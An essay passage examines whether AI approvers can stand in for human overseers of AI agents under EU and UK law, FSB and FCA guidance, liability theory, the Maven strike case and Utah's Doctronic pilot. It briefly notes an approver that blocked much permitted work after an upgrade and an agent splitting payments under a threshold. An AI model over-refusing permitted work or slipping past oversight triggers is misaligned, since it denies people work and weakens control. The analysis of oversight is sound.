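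The Act describes only the overseer's qualities and leaves the company to find the person. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the requirement. The second complaint goes too far, since national market surveillance authorities will generally enforce the high-risk rules. McClune also recalls a news report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company could similarly appoint a human overseer and unknowingly end up with an AI approver.

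### Which agents count, and from when

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the ordinary definition of an AI system covers them. An agent can be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, and essential services such as credit.

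A coding agent that clears old files from a project folder does none of this, but its classification depends on how the provider presents it. Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't prevent that classification if the marketing promotes those uses. An office agent advertised with a demonstration of CV sorting could therefore be high-risk even if most customers use it to book travel.

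Customers can take on a provider's duties too. If a company takes an agent that wasn't high-risk and adapts it to screen job applicants, the company has to meet the provider's obligations, including the design requirements in Article 14.

Under the draft, adding a human reviewer also doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. Providers can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts either, because components that together materially influence a decision about someone count as one system, including when they are linked agents. An AI approver that decides whether a recruitment agent's rejections go out would therefore probably be part of the high-risk system, and the human would have to oversee it too.

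These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Classification has been difficult in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 exercise in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI, although that was before the Commission drafted its guidance.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

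### Three roles for an AI approver

An AI approver can't replace the human overseer, because Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act both specify natural persons. Neither article makes an exception for a model that performs better than people, as auto mode did when it stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did.

An AI approver could still take over individual decisions, because the Act doesn't generally require a person to make each one. The provider would then have to show that people can effectively oversee the agent and the approver together. A provider that relies only on human approval may also struggle to show that its oversight is effective if people approve almost every prompt.

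An AI approver fits Article 14 well as a tool for the overseer. The article calls for interfaces and methods that help people monitor and interpret a system, and a model that flags odd decisions and explains them could do that. But an overseer who sees only the flagged decisions relies on the approver for the rest, which is the automation bias that Article 14 warns about. The overseer therefore needs access to the decisions the approver allowed and enough time to inspect some of them.

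Adding an AI approver to full human oversight raises no legal difficulty. Article 14 treats human oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. One of those requirements is robustness, which providers may achieve through technical redundancy. A company might also argue that a good approver lowers the risk and so justifies lighter human oversight. The requirement that oversight match the risk supports some reduction, but not the removal of human oversight altogether.

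### An agent that screens job applicants

In its published examples, the European Commission classifies a recruitment tool that scores and ranks applicants as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. The Commission exempts tools that only schedule interviews or only confirm professional credentials against an official register.

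In a hypothetical example, an employer's agent reads 1,000 applications, shortlists 100 and rejects 900, 45 of them by mistake. An AI approver checks every rejection against the job criteria and flags 40, including 27 of the mistakes.

If the approver replaces the recruiter, it cancels the 40 rejections it flagged and the agent sends the other 860. Nobody at the company can review or reverse them, so the arrangement does not comply with Article 14, no matter how accurate the approver is.

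If the approver is a tool, a recruiter reads the 40 applications it flagged and decides. At two minutes each, this takes 80 minutes, compared with 30 hours for all 900. But 18 mistaken rejections remain among the 860 it didn't flag. If the recruiter also reads 100 of those at random, there is about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake that the approver missed. This looks much more like the monitoring that Article 14 describes. The recruiter must also be able to reinstate applicants and stop the agent, which is easier if the employer holds the rejection emails for a day.

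If the approver is an extra safeguard, the recruiter reviews all 900 rejections and the approver also checks them. This is the safest reading of the law, but the review takes 30 hours, and a recruiter who has just agreed with the agent 300 times may not read the next application closely.

The employer would also have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. The random sample does little for individual applicants, because on average it would find only two of the 18 whom the agent and the approver both wrongly turned down. The other 16 would have to turn to data protection law, since Article 14 is mainly about whether people can control the system.

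### When a decision is "solely automated"

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act applies alongside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR is already in force and covers automated decisions whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

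An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In the recruitment example, the agent and the approver decide the 860 unflagged rejections between them. A second model adds no human involvement, so these decisions are still solely automated, except for the 100 that the recruiter reads. The employer might justify the automated decisions as necessary for a contract. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications would have a weaker case, because 30 hours of reading is tedious but feasible.

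Under the same guidelines, human involvement is more than a token gesture only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatic result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer has that influence. A recruiter who reads the application and sometimes disagrees with the result would probably pass this test, but one who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would probably fail.

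A decision may still count as automated even if a person signs off on it at the end. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If recruiters nearly always follow an agent's ranking, a rejected applicant could argue that the ranking was the real decision. That argument would extend the ruling from lending to hiring, though the extension is a natural one.

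Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025. A firm no longer needs one of the three justifications unless its decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information. People can still contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The amended law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

An employer with a valid justification could let the agent decide without prior approval, provided a capable person reconsiders the decision when an applicant objects. That person would see fewer cases than someone approving every decision, and would have the applicant's own account, which an approver would lack. But applicants who never learn why they were rejected are unlikely to object.

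The employer will also need to show what its reviewers did. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a discussion platform hosted by the Commission, distinguishes recording that oversight occurred from showing how it was done for a particular decision. Its example is whether a hospital could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what the doctor saw, which version of the model was running and what else the doctor knew. A log entry reading "approved by J. Smith" would not be enough to show this.

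UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, says it is unclear how the human-in-the-loop provisions in the AI Act and in EU and UK data protection law apply to agents. It adds that some see human oversight as fundamentally at odds with the purpose of agentic AI.

### Asking for approval only above a threshold

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulation worldwide, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

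In October, however, the FSB called for more human oversight of agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB strengthened this part of its June draft because of feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks.

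The two positions are compatible because a bank can remain accountable for everything an agent does while requiring a person to approve only a small part of it. This also spares people's attention, provided the triggers pick out the right cases.

A bank might, for instance, require human approval for any payment above £10,000 and any payment to a new supplier. An AI approver could screen the other payments, but if it approved a payment that met either trigger, that would not be the human approval that the FSB recommends. Codex's sandbox boundary works somewhat like a trigger, but with Auto-review turned on, requests to cross it go to another model instead of a person.

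Fixed triggers are easy to check, but an agent can avoid them unintentionally. If it pays a £45,000 bill in five instalments of £9,000, no single payment reaches the limit, so a bank would also need a trigger for the running total. A model could look for suspicious patterns that fixed limits miss, but if the model alone decided when to involve a person, no one at the bank would be alerted to the cases it missed.

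The FSB also dropped a guideline that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now wants firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of trusting agents with the same permissions as employees. A bank judges how far to trust a new clerk partly from experience with other clerks. That experience is a poor guide to an agent that can handle hundreds of invoices correctly and then do something no clerk would think of.

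### The firm stays responsible

In November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds the AI system or buys it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

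The FCA doesn't plan extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones. One is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. Another is the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of the business. If a firm breaks the rules in an executive's area, the FCA can take action against that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

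A senior manager could argue that a well-tested AI approver was a reasonable step, perhaps a better one than a tired clerk. The manager would need evidence about the firm's own agents, because auto mode's success with obviously dangerous commands is weak evidence that an AI approver would catch mistaken loan decisions. A manager who had simply accepted the vendor's miss rate would have a weaker argument.

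Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's FCA, expects meaningful human oversight to remain essential to investors' confidence, according to Charltons Quantum. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits. Clear limits matter at least as much as the choice of approver, since all three AI approvers in the outside test did badly when nobody had stated what the agent was allowed to touch.

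Customers are also starting to use their own AI agents. Shortly before issuing its guidance, the FCA published a joint statement on personal AI agents with Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators, the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In its guidance, the FCA asks firms to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It says firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on.

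This situation is new for the bank because it may have no control over the approver. Suppose a customer's agent proposes a £2,000 transfer, an AI approver on the customer's laptop allows it, and the bank receives a valid instruction. The approver's verdict might reassure the bank that the payment is sensible, but the bank still has to establish whether the customer consented.

### One bank in two jurisdictions

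A bank that uses the same agent to decide on personal loans in Dublin and London illustrates the difference between the two approaches. Annex III of the AI Act covers assessing a person's creditworthiness, so from December 2027 the Dublin branch will need competent people who can override the agent and stop it. The Act lets financial firms meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but this exception doesn't apply to the duty to assign human overseers.

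In London, the FCA would ask whether the bank understands the agent and controls its risks, and a senior manager would have to defend the arrangement. The bank could let an AI approver do most of the checks if it could show that this protects customers. In Dublin, the same evidence might justify having people check fewer loans, but the bank would still need human overseers. In both cities, data protection law would separately require the bank to give rejected borrowers a way to reach a human.

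Suppose the agent pays the bank's suppliers. Annex III doesn't list supplier payments, so Article 14 would not apply, even to a €10 million payment, unless the provider had also sold the agent for high-risk uses. The Dublin branch would rely on the governance rules in EU financial law, which also hold the bank responsible for its operations. In London, the bank and its senior managers would remain accountable for the agent, as they were with loans. The FSB's recommended triggers would be useful in both branches, though the FSB can't enforce them itself.

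If the rules require a capable overseer, an inspector can check, for example, who the overseer is, what training they have had and whether they can stop the agent before anything goes wrong. However, a bank could pass that inspection with an overseer who approves nearly everything. Holding the firm accountable gives it a reason to make sure its checks work, but how strong that reason is depends on the regulator's ability to discover when they don't. Customers may lose money before the regulator finds out.

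## Whether an AI's approval can carry authority and responsibility

A regulator can hold a company responsible for everything its AI agents do without settling who authorized a particular action. Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent pay its suppliers. The finance director has written a standing instruction to pay invoices of up to £50,000 from approved suppliers once the goods have arrived. The agent proposes to pay a £40,000 invoice for timber. An AI approver compares the payment with the invoice and the delivery record, finds that they match, and allows it. But half the timber was rotten, and the warehouse manager had rejected it in an e-mail to the supplier that neither model could see. The supplier then goes bankrupt, and the company has little hope of recovering the £20,000 it paid for the rotten timber.

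The director authorized payments of this kind, although she never considered damaged goods. The approver can give a reason for allowing this one, and the company can check that the amounts matched. That reason may not be the whole explanation, because the reasoning an agent writes down doesn't always reflect what drove its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Only the director can explain why the approver read delivery records and not complaints. The warehouse manager knew enough to stop the payment, but nobody asked him. The director could have prevented the payment months earlier by giving the approver access to the warehouse's complaints.

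A human clerk with the same two documents might well have paid too. But a clerk could have phoned the warehouse, and the company could ask the clerk afterwards why they hadn't.

### Who pays for the mistake

The furniture maker bears this loss unless its contract with the approver's vendor provides otherwise. If the agent had harmed someone outside the company, for instance by sending a client's money to the wrong place, that person could sue. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply US law to such cases. A company may be liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent without reasonable care, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. Under vicarious liability, it may have to pay for what an agent did within the scope of its job, even if the company was careful.

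Courts developed these rules for human agents, who agree to act for someone else. Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI agents can enter such a relationship, because these agents can't consent to it. Other scholars would treat the AI as a defective product and make its maker liable even if the maker had been careful. The maker can often find and fix a defect more easily than the customer can, but it can't foresee every use, so Gabison and Xian expect the two to divide the risk by contract. Under any of these approaches a person or a company pays, because the AI approver has no money of its own.

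### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Whether the furniture maker loses anything by replacing a human approver depends on why it had one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. The last column of the table extends that list to AI approvers.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Could an AI approver do it? |
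|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Yes, if it has the right evidence |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Partly; it can block actions |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable | Partly; people may not accept its reasons |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Doubtful |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | No |
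| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes, perhaps too easily |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Barely; it takes seconds |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Often |

The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions only needs to understand them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to state which role they have in mind.

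They also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to supply whatever the algorithm lacks and ignore how each affects the other's work. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human reviewed them and 44% were wrong when one did. The reviewers seem to have helped a good deal, though they may have seen different cases. Even so, a system that wrongly accuses so many people needs more than human review.

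A company makes the opposite mistake if it replaces a clerk with a model because the model catches more errors. It has considered only the clerk's corrective role, and may not notice that it has also lost the person suppliers used to call.

### Authority given in advance

People often authorize actions without approving each one. When a company pays wages by standing instruction, for example, the authority comes from the company, not the bank's computer. An AI approver might likewise need no authority of its own, because it would only judge whether a payment falls within what the finance director has already authorized.

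Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give this view some philosophical support in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote about weapons, because many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over them but nobody had worked out what it meant. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since that person may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argue that a person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. Instead, they set two necessary conditions.

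Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those were different. They give the example of a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The furniture maker's approver has a similar fault. The director required delivery before payment because she wanted usable timber, but the approver responded to an entry in the delivery record, which would have been the same whether the timber was sound or rotten.

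The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the approver never checks the condition of goods, but consider payments the customer's responsibility. The director accepts that payments are her responsibility, but believes that the approver checks the goods. Then nobody meets the condition, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

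An AI approver could meet both conditions if it received the warehouse's complaints and the director knew its limits. The best reply is that instructions don't cover every case. "Once the goods have arrived" doesn't settle whether rotten timber counts, so an approver that decides the point is making a choice the director never made. This happens often when instructions are loose, as they were in the outside test of three AI approvers. Defenders of delegation can answer that the approver should send unclear cases to the director, but that helps only when it recognizes that a case is unclear, and in the timber case it saw two documents that agreed.

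### When a signature hides the cause

Another argument for replacing human approvers with AI is that people affected by a payment mainly need it to be correct. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If that held for payments, insisting on a human check would cost somebody money. This is a strong argument about the corrective role of approval, as long as the evidence comes from similar decisions, but it doesn't address approval's other roles.

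Human approval can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight the policies require. It also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

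The blame may then fall on whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the human operator's expense. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. Operators had shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But they had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident.

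Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. Autopilots now do most of the flying, but a US regulation still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Control has spread, she writes, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". She doesn't object to the automation, which has made flying much safer.

The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the machine had indicated to its operators that it hadn't delivered the dose. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

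If the furniture maker had employed a clerk to approve 400 payments a day from the same two documents, the clerk's name would be on the timber payment, and an angry manager might blame the clerk without investigating further. With an AI approver, there is no clerk to blame, so people are more likely to examine the director's instructions and the vendor's design. This seems to me the best argument for replacing a nominal human approver, and it doesn't depend on the model being more accurate.

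Critics can reply that the blame may just move to someone else, such as the warehouse manager who put his complaint in an e-mail instead of the delivery record. To guard against this, Crootof and colleagues propose that a person can fairly be responsible for a final decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. The clerk had power but little information or time, while the director had all four when she set the system up. Two legal proposals take a similar approach. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls for law that assigns responsibility without making scapegoats of people who couldn't have prevented a failure, and *Humans Outside the Loop* would shift liability towards the makers of AI products.

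### What sanctions would an approver feel?

The most familiar objection to replacing human approvers with AI is that nobody can punish an AI. A clerk who might be fired has a reason to be careful, and firing a clerk visibly punishes a mistake. A company can switch to another model, but that doesn't harm the old one in any ordinary sense. Elish accepts that it's reasonable to hold people accountable, because non-human entities can't answer to society in the same way.

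Defenders of substitution can reply that sanctions should fall on those who can change the system. A fine gives the furniture maker or its vendor a reason to test the approver, whereas if a clerk is sacked, the next clerk may be given the same two documents. I find this convincing where the responsible people are easy to identify, but often they aren't. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which a model's developer, the company that builds an agent on it and the company that uses the agent share responsibility. The furniture maker could partly solve this by naming the person who answers for the approver before the first payment is made.

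### Who approves the approver?

If an agent needs an approver because it makes mistakes, then an approver that makes mistakes seems to need one too. Adding another model at the top doesn't end this regress, and it may not help much in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, which by then had a second AI agent as its chief executive, lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. It also gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

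Human organizations face the same regress, since managers check clerks and auditors check managers. As far as accuracy is concerned, a company can stop adding checks, whether by people or models, when the next one would cost more than the losses it prevents. If the checkers share blind spots, the company may need to stop sooner or look for a different kind of check.

However many accurate models approve a payment, they can't authorize it unless someone entitled to spend the money has permitted it. That authority has to come from a person or an institution, but no person has to review every payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result. A director who turns on an AI approver, knowing roughly what it misses, is in much the same position.

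To know what a large model misses, the director needs results from tests on invoices like her own, but she doesn't need to understand the model's internal workings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. A vendor that gave the director no way to run trial invoices would fail in that duty and deserve more of the blame.

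### People who never agreed to it

The director's consent doesn't bind everyone her decision affects. Suppose the approver makes the opposite mistake and blocks a correct £8,000 payment to a self-employed upholsterer who never agreed to have a model approve or reject her invoice. The upholsterer then can't pay her assistant.

She didn't choose the company's previous clerk either. Her contract is with the furniture maker, which still owes her the money, and she can demand it. This is a good answer for businesses that deal with each other by choice, provided that they can reach someone at the other company. It is much weaker for someone accused of fraud by a government agency, because that person can't choose to deal with a different agency.

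Green proposes a substitute for individual consent when government agencies use algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. People in the minority still wouldn't have consented, but the agency would have had to defend the delegation in public. Under this proposal, an agency could argue for either an AI approver or a human one, but it would have to justify its choice.

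### Supporting the overseer instead

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design the work so that using agents doesn't wear down the attention and skill that oversight needs, rather than choose between a tired human approver and none. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and make sure they don't benefit from approving.

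Some of these measures could use software to check properties that need no judgement, or "guardian agents" to watch for signs that a reviewer's attention is failing. Mitchell and colleagues therefore accept AI that checks other AI. They object to the idea that better-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete, because that idea relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

An advocate of replacing human approvers might answer that these measures are a lot of work to fix a poor check. Most of them come from other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues call for tests with agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that curb overreliance. The measures also take time. If the furniture maker's clerk spent one minute recording an independent judgement on each of the day's 400 payments, the task would take six hours and forty minutes.

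Mitchell and colleagues want employers to treat human attention as scarce and save it for decisions that need it. In practice, this leaves most routine payments to machines, so their position on those payments is close to that of the advocates of replacement.

They differ in how they affect the people who remain. If an AI approver handles 395 payments and sends the clerk the five hardest, the clerk gradually forgets what an ordinary payment looks like. The director may also lose her sense of what the approver gets wrong, and then nobody meets the tracing condition. A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because the director needs that understanding to remain responsible for the system, whoever checks the payments. This is a reason to keep some people practised at checking payments, perhaps by having the clerk decide twenty random ones a week without help, but it doesn't show that a person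 should approve all 400.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. This could also help settle the disagreement. The furniture maker could plant invoices for damaged goods and give the same ones to the clerk and the AI approver. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

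### Maven and the school in Minab

Human approval matters most when the decision is whether to kill. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported.

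The total of a thousand targets in 24 hours isn't enough to determine how long anyone looked at each one or what they saw. A single officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, and the approval could hardly have meant anything. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

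Each suspected cause would make different people responsible. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have reviewed the file carefully and still approved the target, and the people who maintained the file would bear much of the blame. If someone ignored a warning, that person may have had the knowledge and power to prevent the deaths. If officers relied too heavily on AI, the commanders who set the pace and arranged the training share the blame. Knowing that a human made the final decision doesn't help an investigator choose among these explanations.

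An AI approver with the same outdated file could have made the same mistake. Software that refused any target whose intelligence was older than a set limit might have helped, but it would have supported an officer's decision without replacing it. Replacing the officer would also remove someone who can refuse an order and testify about it afterwards. The dignitary role hardly matters when a company buys timber, but it matters most here. The people in a building have a claim to have a human decide whether to attack it, while an incoming missile, as Crootof and colleagues observe, has no such claim.

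Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that future weapons could stay under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack. They thought the systems of 2018 couldn't do so on a changing battlefield, because those systems couldn't reliably tell civilians from fighters, for example. Their conditions are also demanding for a system that keeps a human in the loop. To judge whether the officer who approved the Minab strike was in control, an investigator would need to know how old the intelligence on the screen was, how long the officer had to examine it, and what would have happened if the officer had refused.

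## Who certifies agents that act in the world

The furniture maker's finance director can test an AI approver on her own invoices before relying on it. A patient who asks an AI agent to renew a prescription cannot test it first, and has to trust someone else's judgement that the agent is fit for the job. Certification could provide that judgement, but governments can let agents work without it. In January 2026, Utah began letting an agent renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Yet the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says that the state neither endorses nor approves Doctronic's use of AI.

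### What a certificate could cover

The agent in Utah comes from Doctronic, a New York start-up, and a language model is only one part of it. The surrounding software reads a photograph of the patient's pill bottle, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The agent's permissions restrict it to a list of drugs. The organization behind the agent employs the doctors and reports to the state. A certificate could cover the model, the software, the permissions, the organization or some combination, and people who rely on the certificate need to know which of these it covers.

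A patient wouldn't learn much from a certificate for the model alone, because the same model can behave differently in different software, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues found with clarifying questions. A certificate for the organization could show that Doctronic trains its doctors and keeps good records, but the agent might still make bad decisions. Permissions are the easiest part to certify, since anyone can check whether a drug is on the list. They also limit the damage a poor model can do.

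An update to any of these parts can make a certificate out of date. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model behind Claude Code's approver, the approver missed less but blocked far more permitted work. Test results for the old version would have predicted neither change. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can also "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found some of its refusals too cautious. The tuned version might well be better, but the doctors' published verdicts are about the earlier version.

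TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary on Utah that once a customer has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah has some protection, since Doctronic must follow its written proposal and needs the state's written permission to amend it. But the proposal already provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and no clause requires Doctronic to repeat the first phase of checks after an update. A useful certificate would list the versions it covers and the changes that would end it, terms that medical licences need less because doctors change slowly.

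### One renewal or a class of renewals

Suppose a patient asks for another 90 days of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. A doctor who approves the request judges that this patient can safely keep taking it. A body that certifies an agent would judge only that the agent decides such requests well enough in general, and it can be right about that even when the agent gets a particular request wrong. If the body certified that at most one in 1,000 of the agent's renewals is dangerous, the agent could make 50 dangerous renewals out of 50,000 in a year and still meet the standard. An approver, human or AI, has to try to stop each of those 50.

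A certificate is also evidence only of how an agent handles cases like those in its tests. The tests may not cover a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, and then somebody has to judge that request individually.

Utah uses both methods. The agreement permits a class of actions, but in the first phase a doctor also approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In every phase, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, although they may know little of what the patient told the agent.

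### What Utah authorized

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a program that lets companies test AI under temporary waivers of state rules. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". They could waive only state rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

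The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements. Many are routine treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma or depression, and it also includes contraceptives and vitamins. A few, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, carry more serious risks. The state has since removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, and Fierce Healthcare now counts 191. The agreement excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic chose to leave out injectable drugs. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new one or change the treatment.

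Patients first prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The agent then asks about their symptoms, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. The agent must pass the case to a doctor if it looks complex or the information conflicts, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

In its proposal, Doctronic cites a study that its founders co-wrote. Across 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is quite unlike deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the pilot itself had to supply the evidence on renewals.

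### 250 patients, then 1,000

The agreement withdraws the doctors' checks in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Other accounts give different numbers. Medical Economics reports 250 checks for each class of drug, which would total 2,250 across the nine listed classes. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would cut that phase's reviews from 1,000 patients to about 100. The signed text supports neither version, though the director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing.

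Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), so reaching 250 patients doesn't automatically end the advance check. The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often its doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score, so officials will have to decide what is good enough.

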